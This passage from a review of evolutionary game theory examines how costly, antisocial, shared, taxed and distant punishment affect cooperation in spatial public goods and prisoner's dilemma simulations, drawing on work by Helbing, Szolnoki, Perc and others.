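Punishing defectors can also help cooperators when no cooperators punish. *Punish, but not too hard* includes a second model with only cooperators, plain defectors and punishing defectors. At r = 3.8, cooperators can survive alongside plain defectors without help, so the model tests whether punishment by defectors improves the cooperators' position.

Helbing and colleagues show how it does so in a run with a fine of 0.6 and a cost of 0.05 on an 800 × 800 lattice. At first, both kinds of defector exploit the scattered cooperators. Plain defectors do better because they don't bear the cost of punishing, and the punishing defectors become rare. Clusters of cooperators then begin to recover through network reciprocity. Once enough punishing defectors are present among the cooperators, the two strategies spread together in an almost constant ratio and displace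 the plain defectors.

The payoffs may explain how the partnership works. If a plain defector and a punishing defector are neighbours among cooperators, the plain defector loses 0.3 to fines while the punishing defector loses only 0.025 by imposing them, so the plain defector will tend to copy the other. A punishing defector with only cooperators nearby neither imposes nor receives fines. It exploits the cooperators as much as a plain defector would, but it keeps other defectors from settling nearby.

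Punishers do best apart from cooperators, but punishing defectors need to be mixed with them in the right proportion. If only cooperators took over the area that plain defectors lost, there would be too few punishing defectors nearby to protect it, and plain defectors could return. If only punishing defectors took it over, they would have too few cooperators to exploit. Neither strategy can therefore advance far without the other, which explains why the ratio between them stays so steady.

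### Why a large fine breaks the alliance

At r = 3.8, the alliance forms only if the cost of punishing is below about 0.095. As the fine rises at a low cost, the surviving strategies change three times:

1. Cooperators and plain defectors share the lattice, as they would without punishment.
2. Punishing defectors abruptly replace the plain defectors, and the cooperators' share jumps.
3. Plain defectors return, and all three strategies coexist.
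4. Punishing defectors die out, leaving cooperators and plain defectors.

With a cost of 0.01, plain defectors return at a fine of about 2.17, and punishing defectors disappear at about 3.88. Beyond that point the population is the same as it would be with no fine, because no one is left to impose one. The cooperators' share is therefore highest at an intermediate fine, which explains the warning in the paper's title.

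Large fines backfire because punishing defectors fine each other. Two neighbouring punishing defectors each reduce the other's payoff by β/2, which is 0.3 at a fine of 0.6 but 1.94 at a fine of 3.88. At r = 3.8, a defector earns 2.72 more than a neighbouring cooperator with the same number of other contributors around it. At the higher fine, one punishing neighbour removes most of that lead, and two remove more than the whole lead.

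Large fines therefore keep punishing defectors sparse. Since a player can fine only those within two steps, some cooperators have no punishing defector close enough to protect them, and plain defectors can exploit them without being fined. Helbing and colleagues also attribute the collapse to a shortage of punishing defectors. A high synergy factor r weakens the alliance too, because it keeps all defectors scarce. The alliance no longer forms once r reaches about 4.7.

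### Defectors who fine contributors

Most of these models assume that only defectors can be fined, which favours contributors. Antisocial punishment removes this assumption. *Evolutionary Game Dynamics, Cooperation, and Costly Punishment* (Armao, 2009) examines the consequences in a very large well-mixed population. Pairs of players choose whether to help each other at a cost and can then pay to fine their partner.

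If only cooperators can punish and only defectors can be fined, a population of punishers can resist a stray defector, provided the fine exceeds the cost of helping. But antisocial punishment, in which defectors fine cooperators, protects a population of defectors in the same way. Antisocial punishers incur no costs when they meet each other, while a stray cooperator bears both the cost of helping and the fine. Armao's thesis, which presents joint work with David Rand, Mayuko Nakamaru and Hisashi Ohtsuki, concludes that evolution no longer favours cooperation once defectors can fine cooperators.

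The four published their results in *Anti-social punishment can prevent the co-evolution of punishment and cooperation* (2010), which also covers populations on a lattice. Hauser, Nowak and Rand write in *Punishment does not promote cooperation under exploration dynamics* that, in the lattice model, antisocial punishment prevents contributors who arise by mutation from invading a population of defectors. The model uses viability updating instead of imitation, meaning that players with low scores are more likely to die and neighbours' offspring fill the vacant sites.

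Frequent mutations, or random changes of strategy, do not help punishers in a well-mixed population either. When only contributors can punish, these mutations keep producing punishers who fine defectors. When every kind of punishment is possible, they produce antisocial punishers just as often. Hauser and colleagues show that when nearly all changes of strategy are random, the effects of the two kinds of punishers cancel exactly, and contributors are at the same disadvantage as in a game without punishment. In simulations with 100 players in groups of five, punishment also failed to promote cooperation at lower mutation rates.

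These results cast doubt on how well spatial separation protects punishers. It protects them from second-order free-riders because the two groups stop meeting, but it may not protect them from antisocial punishers, whom they meet at the edge of every patch.

### Both kinds of punishment on one lattice

In *Second-order freeriding on antisocial punishment restores the effectiveness of prosocial punishment*, Szolnoki and Perc (2017) added antisocial punishers to the square-lattice model with cooperators, punishers and plain defectors. The groups, the imitation rule and the scaling of fine and cost are the same as in Helbing and colleagues' model. Punishers fine plain defectors and antisocial punishers. Antisocial punishers fine cooperators and punishers, with the same fine and cost, but leave plain defectors alone.

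At r = 3.8, adding antisocial punishers hardly changes the outcome. With a cost of 0.4, punishers displace cooperators at a fine of 0.229 and eliminate defectors at 0.361, the same sequence as in the model without antisocial punishment. Antisocial punishers survive only in a tiny region. At a cost of 0.02, for example, they replace the plain defectors once the fine reaches 0.284 and then coexist with punishers. The punishers' share dips slightly at that fine, but they take over the whole lattice when the fine is somewhat larger.

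At r = 3.0, where cooperators cannot survive without punishers, antisocial punishment is a serious obstacle. If the lattice contains only punishers and antisocial punishers, the punishers die out whatever the fine and cost.

The payoffs at the border help explain this defeat. On a straight front, players on both sides lose 7β/4 to fines and spend 7γ/4 on punishing. These losses cancel, so the cooperating punisher has the same lead that a cooperator would have over a plain defector. That lead is positive at r = 3.0, but real fronts are ragged, and cooperators lose on ragged fronts.

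The table gives the punisher's payoff minus its neighbour's for r = 3.0, β = 0.8 and γ = 0.3, calculated from the published rules.

| Position | Against a plain defector | Against an antisocial punisher |
|---|---|---|
| Straight front | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| The opponent has advanced one step, and the punisher is beside it | −1.3 | −2.1 |
| The punisher has advanced one step, and the opponent is beside it | −2.4 | −4.3 |

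Punishers do worse against antisocial punishers than against plain defectors in all three positions. The difference is largest when a punisher has moved ahead of its front, because many of its neighbors then fine it. At these values, punishers can displace plain defectors but lose ground to antisocial punishers.

### A protective layer of plain defectors

Punishers can take over the lattice when all four strategies are present, even though they lose this direct contest. In a run with r = 3.0, β = 0.8 and γ = 0.36 on an 800 × 800 lattice, both kinds of contributor declined rapidly from the random start, until the cooperators had died out and few punishers remained. Plain defectors and antisocial punishers then held almost the whole lattice. These two strategies earn the same when there are no contributors to fine, so the border between them moved only by neutral drift.

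One cluster of punishers survived in an area of plain defectors and began to grow. It eventually approached areas of antisocial punishers, but a thin layer of plain defectors remained around it. After 6,000 iterations, only punishers were left.

The layer keeps antisocial punishment from spreading into the cluster by imitation. If it is at least two players thick, it also puts the punishers out of reach of antisocial fines. But a layer that merely stood still would not explain the punishers' victory. It moves outward, in the following way:

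1. Punishers displace the plain defectors on the inner side of the layer.
2. This brings the punishers closer to the antisocial punishers on the outer side, who now have contributors in their groups and have to pay to fine them.
3. Plain defectors in the same position do not pay, so they earn more, and the antisocial punishers beside them copy them.
4. The layer thus gains on the outside what it loses on the inside, and the cluster behind it grows.

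When a plain defector and an antisocial punisher stand side by side along a straight front of punishers, both receive the same share of the public good and lose the same amount to fines, but the antisocial punisher also spends 7γ/4 on punishing. At γ = 0.3 this is about 0.53, so the antisocial punisher copies the plain defector with a probability of 74%, and the reverse happens with a probability of 26%.

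Plain defectors are therefore second-order free-riders on antisocial punishment. They benefit when antisocial punishers weaken the contributors, but they don't give up any of their own payoff to punish. Antisocial punishers do, so plain defectors displace them near contributors, just as cooperators displace punishers near defectors. Once no antisocial punishers remain, the plain defectors face only the punishers and lose to them.

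Szolnoki and Perc tested the layer directly by preparing the starting arrangement. They filled a 200 × 200 lattice with antisocial punishers and inserted two patches of punishers, using r = 3.0, β = 0.8 and γ = 0.3. The larger patch was unprotected, while the smaller one had a thin ring of plain defectors around it. The large patch shrank and the small one grew, and within 2,000 iterations punishers filled the whole lattice. Since both patches faced the same opponents under the same rules, the ring is the only plausible reason the smaller one did better.

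A strategy that wins a two-way contest can thus lose when a third strategy is present. Topaz (2026), in *How Withheld Punishment Sustains Anti-Democratic Behavior in an Evolutionary Game*, finds the opposite reversal in a well-mixed model. Opponents of norm-breaking would win a direct contest, but people who refuse to punish norm-breakers and penalise those who do can keep norm-breaking alive.

### Why costlier punishment can favour punishers

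At r = 3.0, the outcome depends on how three strategies displace one another. Antisocial punishers displace punishers, punishers displace plain defectors, and plain defectors displace antisocial punishers if contributors are nearby. Szolnoki and Perc measured how fast each displacement happens by starting simulations with straight borders between the strategies.

The third rate needed a special arrangement, because plain defectors and antisocial punishers are evenly matched on their own. The researchers placed strips of plain defectors, five players wide, between areas of punishers and antisocial punishers, and tracked how the strips moved. With r = 3.0 and a fine of 0.8, the rates changed as follows when the cost of punishment rose:

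| Displacement | Effect of a higher cost | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Antisocial punishers displace punishers | slightly slower | both sides pay more, so the advantage of not contributing matters less |
| Punishers displace plain defectors | slower | only the punishers pay |
| Plain defectors displace antisocial punishers | faster | only the antisocial punishers pay |

A higher cost weakens punishers against plain defectors but can still increase their share, because the three strategies displace one another in a cycle, as pool punishers, defectors and cooperators do. In the simple model of such a cycle, each strategy's share is proportional to the displacement rate between the other two. A higher cost makes plain defectors displace antisocial punishers faster, which favors punishers, and makes punishers displace plain defectors more slowly, which reduces the antisocial punishers' share. The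 simple model leaves out space, and one of the three displacements here happens only near the third strategy, but the model predicts the right direction.

When the cost of punishing is low, plain defectors gain little by not punishing, so antisocial punishers are hard to displace and can take over the lattice. At a somewhat higher cost, such as 0.065 with a fine of 0.52, all three strategies survive in the cycle. At a still higher cost, punishers win outright.

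However, if the cost is too high relative to the fine, punishers cannot displace even plain defectors, and contributors disappear soon after the start. This leaves plain defectors and antisocial punishers, whose shares drift until only one group remains, usually the plain defectors because they tend to be more numerous by then. The cost must therefore be high enough to burden antisocial punishers but low enough for punishers to displace plain defectors. Szolnoki and Perc report that cooperation remains possible at still lower synergy factors if the fine is higher.

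A low cost also favours antisocial punishment in Salahshour's model of punishment funds, but for a different reason, which is that a very low payment into the fund also means very small fines. In a well-mixed population, very low payments led to antisocial punishers, and very high payments led to no punishment. Punishers who fine defectors did best when paying into the fund cost about as much as contributing to the public good.

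### Do small lattices explain the earlier result?

Rand and colleagues reported that the outcome on a lattice depends strongly on the starting shares of the strategies. Szolnoki and Perc attribute this to lattices that were too small. In their view, a small population often loses its punishers before any can form a cluster inside an area of plain defectors. In a large enough population, such a cluster will form somewhere and spread everywhere, whatever the starting shares.

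Their simulations support this for their own model. Even with 640,000 players on the 800 × 800 lattice, the punishers only just survived the early decline, so defectors would often have won on a much smaller one. The prepared test shows that growth does not require a large lattice, since a protected cluster took over a lattice of 40,000 sites without difficulty. The method of replacement does not seem to explain the disagreement either. When Szolnoki and Perc switched from imitation to viability updating, the borders became more ragged and the process slower, but punishers still won.

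It is less clear that the argument refutes the 2010 result as Hauser and colleagues describe it. That result concerns mutants entering a population of defectors, whereas Szolnoki and Perc started with punishers on a quarter of the sites and had no mutations. Under Szolnoki and Perc's payoffs, the starting condition matters a great deal. With r = 3.0, β = 0.8 and γ = 0.3, a plain defector next to a lone punisher copies it with a probability of about one in 5,000 when the two compare payoffs. An antisocial punisher in the same position copies it with a probability of about one in 12 million. Mutant punishers would therefore almost always need to appear in an area of plain defectors, and several would have to survive close together before they could spread. This may eventually happen on a very large lattice, but it is far easier from a random start with many punishers.

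The games also differ. The 2010 study used the prisoner's dilemma, and Armao's analysis includes a version with eight strategies, in which cooperators and defectors can each fine cooperators, defectors, both or neither. Szolnoki and Perc allowed only four strategies. *Strict or Graduated Punishment* (2013) studies players who vary continuously in how much they contribute and punish. It cautions that the effect of antisocial punishment may depend on the available strategies and the population's initial state.

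The 2017 model omits defectors who fine everyone, including the plain defectors in the protective layer. Such a player, placed next to a plain defector with the same surroundings, takes β/2 from that defector but spends 5γ punishing all its partners. At β = 0.8 and γ = 0.3, it gains 0.4 relative to the plain defector and spends 1.5, so the layer should hold. If γ is below 0.08 at the same β, the gain exceeds the spending and the layer might fail. But low punishment costs already favour antisocial punishers in the four-strategy model, so adding this strategy would probably change the details more than the overall pattern. Confirming that would require simulations with the full set of strategies.

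Szolnoki and Perc make a strong case that antisocial punishment need not prevent cooperation in a very large population on a lattice. They call the opposite result "just a finite-size effect", but real populations are finite. If a cluster of punishers barely survives among 640,000 players, a village or fishing fleet that starts from a similar mixture will probably lose its punishers before a protective layer can form.

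## Sharing the cost and choosing whom to punish

In most of the models so far, the same players punish every time and bear the cost of fining nearby defectors. Other models spread the work among contributors, fund it with a tax, or change who gets fined. Many of these changes help contributors against defectors, but cooperators who never punish often survive too and sometimes displace the punishers.

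### Taking turns

Chen, Szolnoki and Perc (2014), in *Probabilistic sharing solves the problem of costly punishment*, let every contributor do some of the punishing. In each game, a contributor punishes with probability p. If at least one contributor in a group of five punishes, every defector there loses the fine β, and those who punished split a bill equal to the total fines. The payoffs are:

- contributor who does not punish this time: r × (contributors)/5 − 1
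- contributor who punishes: r × (contributors)/5 − 1 − β × (defectors)/(punishers)
- defector: r × (contributors)/5 − β if anyone punishes, and r × (contributors)/5 if no one does

Punishing is expensive under this rule. A lone punisher among four defectors pays 4β to take β from each of them.

In a well-mixed population, contributors together pay exactly what defectors together lose. Each contributor therefore loses less than each defector only if contributors are in the majority. If their share of the population is f, they earn more than defectors when

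β × [1 − (1 − pf)⁴] × (2f − 1)/f > 1 − r/5.

The term in square brackets is the chance that at least one of a defector's four partners punishes. If β and p are large enough, the game becomes a coordination game, in which the population ends with everyone contributing or everyone defecting, depending on the initial share of contributors. The share needed for everyone to end up contributing is always above one half, and is about 69% when r = 3.9, β = 0.5 and p = 0.5.

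On the square lattice, contributors can do better by punishing only some of the time. At r = 4 and β = 2, defectors took over when every contributor always punished, but died out when each punished half the time. Without punishment, contributors and defectors coexisted.

The payoff rule may explain why punishing half the time works better. On a straight front where everyone punishes, punishment costs a contributor 4.75β over its five games, with 4β of that coming from the group centred on the defector opposite, where it is the only contributor. If p is one half, it avoids that 4β half the time, and its average total cost falls to 2.70β. Punishment hardly weakens where contributors are common, because in a group with four contributors, at least one punishes 94% of the time. A lone defector surrounded by contributors loses 4.69β on average, compared with 5β when everyone punishes.

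This model has no cooperators who never punish, since anyone who skips one game may have to pay in the next. Chen and colleagues also tested permanent roles, using r = 3.6 and β = 1. Cooperators advanced against defectors only near punishers, and lost the punishers' help as they moved away. Neutral drift also separated cooperators from punishers, and defectors then beat each group. Starting from the same arrangement, contributors who switched roles at random or after every round eliminated the defectors.

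Separation is therefore harmful when neither punishers nor cooperators can resist defectors alone. In the runs where punishers displaced cooperators, the punishers could resist defectors once separated. Here they cannot, because they need cooperators nearby to relieve them of the cost of punishing, just as cooperators need them for protection. Taking turns keeps the two roles together because no one inherits a role permanently.

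### Punishers who differ in how much they punish

A contributor who always refused its turn to punish would save money, so a fuller test has to include such players. In *Competition and cooperation among different punishing strategies*, Chen, Szolnoki and Perc (2015) divided contributors into six types, who punish 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of the time. Players copy one another's type, and the fine and the shared bill work as before. Defectors start with half of the lattice, and the six types share the rest equally.

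At r = 3.5, contributors survive if the fine is above about 0.40 and take over once it reaches about 0.42. At 0.42, the 80% and 100% types could each defeat defectors alone. The 60% type could not, but it survived alongside the 100% type and held almost half of the lattice when the defectors disappeared. The 40% type died out in the same test. On their own, the 40% and 60% types both eventually lose to defectors, but the 60% type loses slowly enough for the stricter punishers to remove the defectors first.

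The cooperators who never punish can benefit in the same way. Alone at r = 3.5, they would quickly die out, but at high fines they make up a considerable share of the final population. A high fine seems to help them by shortening the time defectors have to displace them. Once the defectors are gone, all the remaining types earn the same and their shares drift. This supports the earlier suggestion that many cooperators survived in Brandt and colleagues' model because severe punishment removed defectors before they could do the cooperators much harm.

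At r = 4.0 and a fine of about 0.2, each type of contributor can survive alongside defectors if it is the only type of contributor present. When all six types compete, only the 60% type survives with the defectors. Because defectors remain, the types keep competing, and the most effective one gradually displaces both the free-riders and the stricter punishers. Chen and colleagues found that contributors eliminate defectors at fines above 0.25, and that several types can then survive. The lower fine is therefore better at removing second-order free-riders, even though it leaves some defectors.

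A mild punisher can also become a second-order free-rider on stricter ones. Perc and Szolnoki (2015) studied this in *A double-edged sword*, using the inspection game, a model of crime in which pairs of neighbours interact. Criminals gain from their victims, punishers pay to sanction criminals and receive a reward for it, and ordinary people neither commit crimes nor punish them. When all punishers are alike, the three strategies can displace one another in a cycle. A larger reward for punishers then increases the number of ordinary people, who displace the punishers.

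The researchers then introduced three kinds of punisher, who pay a third, two thirds or all of the full cost and receive a proportional reward. Ordinary people survived over a narrower range of temptations to commit crime, but crime was often higher than with uniform punishers. Runs with only criminals and the two milder kinds of punisher show why:

- When the temptation was low, the stricter punishers could clear criminals from their own area. This left nothing to separate them from the mild punishers, who paid less and displaced them. Criminals then rose to about 46% of the population, because the mild punishers could not eliminate them.
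- At a temptation of 0.9, criminals survived among both kinds of punisher. The areas held by stricter punishers and criminals displaced those held by mild punishers and criminals, and crime settled at about 40%.
- At 0.7, both kinds of punisher survived and crime fell to about 27%.

The stricter punishers therefore won only where they were too weak to remove the criminals, because the remaining criminals separated them from the mild punishers. This is indirect territorial competition between two kinds of punisher, with criminals in the role of defectors.

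### Joining in when others punish

Some contributors might punish only if others are already doing so. *Conditional punishment is a double-edged sword in promoting cooperation* (Huang, Chen and Wang, 2018) adds such players to a public goods game with cooperators, defectors and unconditional punishers. A conditional punisher punishes if the number of unconditional punishers in its group reaches a threshold. Monitoring the others costs it 0.05 per game, even when there is no one to punish. Each punisher fines each defector 1 unit, and the punishers share a cost of 0.8 per defector.

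On a lattice with r = 2.0, the effect depended on the threshold. Without conditional punishers, the final population averaged about 33% punishers and 67% defectors over 30 runs, as would happen if punishers took over in a third of the runs. With a threshold of one, defectors died out, leaving cooperators and unconditional punishers. With a threshold of three, the punishers' average share fell to about 15%, and defectors made up the rest. The lattice had only 100 × 100 sites, so chance extinctions may account for part of these differences.

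The conditional punishers died out in every version because of the monitoring cost. At the low threshold, they apparently lasted long enough to help unconditional punishers survive the early spread of defectors. They also helped the cooperators, who died out without conditional punishers. At the high threshold, conditional punishers mostly behaved like cooperators, so they gave unconditional punishers little help.

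### Paying punishers from a tax

A tax makes cooperators pay for punishment even if they never punish. In *Supporting punishment via taxation in a structured population* (Lee, Cleveland and Szolnoki, 2023), every player pays a tax T in each game, and the punishers in the group share the revenue equally. Each punisher pays a fixed cost G per game, whether or not there are defectors, and fines every defector in the group. Players who punish without contributing can also collect the tax.

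In a group of five with n punishers, each punisher receives 5T/n, so it earns 5T/n − G more than a cooperator in the same group. Three cases follow:

- If T is greater than G, punishers earn more than cooperators even when all the other members punish.
- If T is between G/5 and G, punishers earn more than cooperators when they are rare in the group, and less when they are common.
- If T is at most G/5, punishers never earn more than cooperators.

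This matches the main results on the lattice. When the tax exceeds the cost, punishers usually take over. With a cost of G = 1 and a tax of T = 0.3, a lone punisher earns 0.5 more than a cooperator in its group, but two punishers each earn 0.25 less. In this case, if fines and returns are high enough, punishers and cooperators coexist after the defectors have gone. Their shares would drift under ordinary peer punishment until one disappeared, but the tax gives an advantage to whichever is locally rare.

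At T = 0.2, a lone punisher only breaks even, so cooperators displace punishers directly. Punishers, cooperators and defectors can still coexist if the fine is high and r is low. They do so through the same cycle as under pool punishment, where punishers also pay a fixed cost that cooperators avoid.

Punishers who are paid by others may not need to contribute to the public good. The mercenaries in *Mercenary punishment in structured populations* (Lee, Cleveland and Szolnoki, 2021) don't contribute, so the cooperators who never punish are the only contributors. At r = 3, a mercenary avoids the net cost of contributing, which is 0.4 per game, but bears the cost of guarding. With a fine of 0.4 and no tax, mercenaries take over completely if the cost of guarding is low. This is a poor outcome because they bear that cost to guard a public good to which no one contributes. At a somewhat higher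 cost, cooperators and mercenaries coexist without defectors. At a cost of 0.5, all three strategies survive in a cycle, and at still higher costs only defectors remain.

Average income is highest at an intermediate guarding cost. A tax of 0.2 helps mercenaries take over and raises the guarding cost needed for cooperators to survive beside them. If the fine is low, the tax can also eliminate cooperators, leaving mercenaries and defectors.

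### Fining the neighbours of neighbours

In the models above, punishers can fine the defectors beside them and may take over those defectors' sites. Wen, He and colleagues (2025) also modelled fines on more distant defectors in *Indirect punishment can outperform direct punishment in promoting cooperation in structured populations*. Each player on a square lattice plays a prisoner's dilemma with its eight nearest neighbours. Direct punishers fine defectors among these eight, while distant punishers fine only defectors in the next ring of sixteen sites. Wen and colleagues ran the two kinds of punishment separately, each with cooperators, punishers, defectors and defectors who punish.

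Two cooperating partners earn 1 each, and two defectors earn nothing. A defector paired with a cooperator earns 1.2, while the cooperator loses 0.2. The excess of 0.2 is the dilemma strength, which at this value is high enough for cooperators to die out without punishment. Here β and γ are the amounts that a single fine takes from the defector and the punisher. With γ = 0.03, the results as the fine rises are:

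| | Direct punishment | Distant punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Contributors become established | punishers spread above β = 0.12 | at β = 0.1 |
| Effect of a higher fine | punishers increase | cooperators gradually replace punishers, and cooperation is lost |
| Cooperation returns | not applicable | above β = 0.58 |
| Defectors disappear | at β = 0.26 | at β = 0.66 |

The exact point where cooperation collapses under distant punishment is unclear. At β = 0.2 and a cost below 0.04, distant punishment still produced more cooperation than direct punishment, so the collapse must occur at a higher fine.

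Wen and colleagues explain the early advantage by the number of fines. A defector at the edge of a cluster of punishers has more punishers two steps away than beside it, so it loses more under distant punishment. If each fine costs little to impose, the punishers' total spending barely rises. But distant punishers surrounded by defectors have more targets, and their fines are not concentrated on the defectors they compete with. At β = 0.2, cooperation disappears when the cost exceeds 0.10 under distant punishment and 0.15 under direct punishment.

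Counting the sites on the lattice suggests why distant punishment also lets free-riders back in. This is an inference from the rules, not a result Wen and colleagues report.

| Arrangement | Direct punishment | Distant punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Fines on a lone defector among punishers | 8 | 16 |
| Fines on a defector at a straight front of punishers | 3 | 7 |
| Fines paid for by the punisher opposite | 3 | 7 |
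| Fines on a defector facing one row of cooperators, with punishers behind them | 0 | 5 |

Under direct punishment, cooperators who form a layer between punishers and defectors lose the punishers' protection, because the punishers can't reach even the nearest defectors. Defectors can then displace these cooperators and meet the punishers again. Under distant punishment, the punishers still protect the layer by imposing five fines on each defector opposite, and the cooperators contribute to none of them. If the cooperators gain ground as a result, they take territory that the punishers helped to win by punishing.

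Cooperators also form that layer more easily. When a cooperator and a punisher are neighbors on a straight front, imposing seven distant fines reduces the punisher's payoff by 0.21 in total, and the punisher copies the cooperator with a probability of 89%. With three direct fines, the probability is 71%. A higher fine helps cooperators near punishers as well as the punishers, so cooperators can keep replacing punishers. When too few punishers remain, defectors can take over the cooperators.

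This would also explain why distant punishment needs such a large fine to remove the last defectors. A lone defector earns 2.8 more than its neighbours before punishment. If all contributors punished, distant punishers could remove this lead with a fine of 0.175 each, compared with about 0.35 for direct punishers. The threshold in the simulations is much higher, at 0.66, which suggests that many contributors are no longer punishing. Above 0.58, each fine is presumably large enough for the remaining punishers to protect the other contributors.

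Distant punishment has an advantage only in a narrow range of low fines and costs. When the fine and the cost are both higher, direct punishment works better. When the fine is high but the cost is low, both kinds of punishment produce full cooperation. The same pattern appeared at a dilemma strength of 0.05, where cooperators can survive without punishment.

### Heavier fines where most people contribute

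Punishers can also keep the same targets but vary the fine. In the 2025 model of context-sensitive enforcement, conventional punishers always impose the basic fine, while context-sensitive punishers double both the fine and the cost of imposing it in groups where at least three of the five members contribute. They judge each of their five groups separately, so the same player can double the fine in one group and not in another.

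On a straight front, a context-sensitive punisher pays to impose the equivalent of 10 basic fines, while the defector opposite loses the equivalent of 11 if all the contributors use this rule. Under the reverse rule, which doubles fines where contributors are in the minority, the punisher pays for 11 and the defector loses 10. With a fine of 0.5 and a cost of 0.4 per defector, punishing improves the punisher's position relative to the defector by 1.5 under the first rule and 0.6 under the second, compared with 0.7 for conventional punishers.

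This fits the lower threshold that Lee and colleagues found for the first rule at r = 2.5. Their 15% saving comes from comparing the rule with its reverse, not with a population that has only conventional punishers. However, conventional punishers prevail under the reverse rule, so its threshold is probably close to what they would need by themselves.

The rule does not eliminate the second-order free-riders. A cooperator surrounded by punishers is safe from defectors without punishing anyone. Just above the threshold, context-sensitive punishers hold about 80% of the lattice. As the fine rises further, their share falls, and conventional punishers and cooperators increase. In one run at a fine of 0.5, the defectors died out and left 7.5% cooperators, 49.5% conventional punishers and 43% context-sensitive punishers.

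Rare mutations did not change the final shares in the simulations at r = 2.5, although they helped punishers displace cooperators in Helbing and colleagues' work. This may be because the cooperators here are scattered among punishers instead of forming large patches, so punishers soon fine a new defector that appears beside a cooperator.

At r = 4.0, cooperators can survive without punishers, and the rule is even less effective at removing cooperators. With a fine of 0.5 and a cost of 0.9, cooperators held about half of the lattice and defectors held almost all the rest. Context-sensitive punishers held about 4% of it when the strategies started in stripes, and less than 1% when they started at random.

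## Other networks and other rules of replacement

Punishers displaced cooperators on a square lattice where nobody moves, everyone has four neighbours, and strategies spread by imitation. Researchers have changed each of these features, though seldom with viable cooperators, punishers and defectors in the same model. Punishers still beat defectors under most of these changes, but their success against cooperators is less robust.

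### Shuffled links

On a square lattice, two neighbours of the same player often have a second neighbour in common, which helps patches stay compact. Helbing and colleagues removed this feature from a lattice of 400 × 400 players by rewiring the links at random with a probability of 99%, while keeping four neighbours for every player. With r = 3.5 and a cost of 0.05, the average results of ten runs were similar to those on the original lattice. Networks with mostly local links and a few long-distance ones also gave similar results.

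Rewiring gives clusters of players many more links to outsiders. On a lattice, a square block of 100 players has 40 links to players outside it. A connected cluster of 100 players in a large random network contains almost no loops, so about 202 links lead outside, or two per member. Punishers evidently don't need patches with a large interior shielded from outsiders to survive.

The test is weaker evidence about cooperators, because at r = 3.5 they die out on the lattice even without punishers. Helbing and colleagues mention similar results at other parameter values but don't show them. A rewired network at r = 4.4, where punishers have to displace cooperators that can survive on their own, would be a better test.

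### Larger groups

Punishers also displaced cooperators in the larger groups that Helbing and colleagues tested, which had up to 25 members. In *Punish, but not too hard*, they call the limited number of neighbours the "only crucial feature" of the population's structure. Interactions remain quite local even in the largest of these groups. If a group of 25 is a block of 5 × 5 sites, each player shares a group with 80 others, compared with 12 in the original model, but 80 players are only 0.05% of a 400 × 400 lattice.

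Spatial structure should stop protecting punishers from cooperators as groups approach the size of the population. Suppose a single group contains everyone, but players still stand on a lattice and copy only their neighbours. All players receive the same share of the pool, and every defector pays the same total fine wherever it stands. Cooperators therefore do better than punishers at every border with defectors, because the defectors they face are fined just as much without their paying to punish. Separate patches help punishers only if their fines fall mainly on nearby defectors.

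A formula from Wang and colleagues shows how quickly the required fine can grow. Like their formula for pool punishment, it assumes k neighbours per player and weak selection, meaning that payoffs barely influence copying. Rare punishers can always spread among defectors if the fine exceeds

k(k + 1)/3 × (1 − r/(k + 1) + γ) − γ,

where the fine and the cost γ are again the most a player can lose in one group. If a contributor gets back 0.7 of each unit and the cost is 0.1, the threshold is about 2.6 with four neighbours, 9.5 with eight and 80 with 24. It keeps rising with k, which matches the result that no fine can eliminate the risk of universal defection in a well-mixed population.

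The exact values depend on weak selection. With four neighbours, r = 2.0 and a cost of 0.1, the formula gives a fine of 4.57, while punishers in the simulations with K = 0.5 needed a fine of only 0.978. For fines between about 0.72 and 4.57, the theory predicts that the starting shares decide whether contributors or defectors win. For fines below about 1.3, contributors need a larger starting share on the network than in a well-mixed population.

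Networks can do worse here because weak selection removes the usual benefit of clustering. Under this copying rule, contributing without punishment succeeds only if r exceeds the group size, both on a network and in a mixed population. A large fine does not remove the second-order free-riders either. Once the defectors are gone, cooperators and punishers coexist and their shares drift. Wang and colleagues add that cooperators may eventually die out if a few defectors keep arriving.

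### Unequal numbers of neighbours

In many social networks, a few people have far more contacts than everyone else. Based on games without punishment, Helbing and colleagues expected this inequality to reduce free-riding, but they did not test it with punishers. The review *Evolutionary games on graphs* reports that highly connected players, or hubs, can greatly increase cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, and that the effect vanishes if the links between hubs are cut.

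Hubs help cooperation because they play many games and can earn a lot. Neighbours who copy a cooperating hub increase its earnings, but those who copy a defecting hub stop providing the benefits it was exploiting, so its earnings fall.

It isn't clear that hubs would help punishers against cooperators. If hubs allow cooperators to eliminate defectors on their own, punishers lose the opponents they have an advantage over. Punishing from a hub could also greatly reduce a punisher's payoff. In a game between pairs, a punisher with 50 defecting neighbours loses payoff for each of the 50 fines it imposes, while each defector receives only one fine from it. A defecting hub surrounded by punishers is fined by all of them, while each punisher loses payoff for only one fine against it. Hubs may therefore make early success or failure more decisive, depending on which strategy occupies them.

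*When Costly Punishment Becomes Evolutionarily Beneficial* (2020) compares regular networks, including lattices, with networks where players have unequal numbers of neighbours. Punishment never became the only surviving strategy on either kind, but populations that started with punishers reached high average payoffs on all the networks when punishers could evolve into more successful strategies. A population may thus benefit from punishers who later disappear, though punishers fare better in the model of Helbing and colleagues.

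### Players who move

Movement can bring separated punishers and cooperators back together. It also changes who benefits from a fine, since a reformed defector may soon have different partners. Patrick Roos, Michele Gelfand, Dana Nau and Ryan Carr studied a related problem in *High strength-of-ties and low mobility enable the evolution of third-party punishment* (2014). In third-party punishment, someone not involved in an offence punishes the offender. The University of Maryland's *Crime and punishment* illustrates the paper's prediction with a shopper who sees a theft and may be more likely to report it in a local shop with familiar owners than in a distant city. In *evolution of third party punishment*, Roos adds that responsible punishers can take over a population when social ties are strong.

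Moving can also let punishers avoid the cost of punishment. Cong, Zhao and colleagues (2017), in *Individual mobility promotes punishment in evolutionary public goods games*, let punishers leave a group instead of fining its defectors. Players occupied half the sites of the network, and each punisher left if the number of defectors in its group exceeded a threshold. With a threshold of zero, punishers left whenever there was a defector, and with a high threshold they always stayed to punish.

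When only punishers and defectors were present, the best threshold depended on the cost of punishing. When the cost was low, punishers did best by always staying. At a cost of 0.7 and a fine of 1, an intermediate threshold let them succeed at a lower synergy factor. Leaving at the first sight of a defector was never best, whatever the cost. Cong and colleagues compare very frequent movement to mixing the population, which favours defectors.

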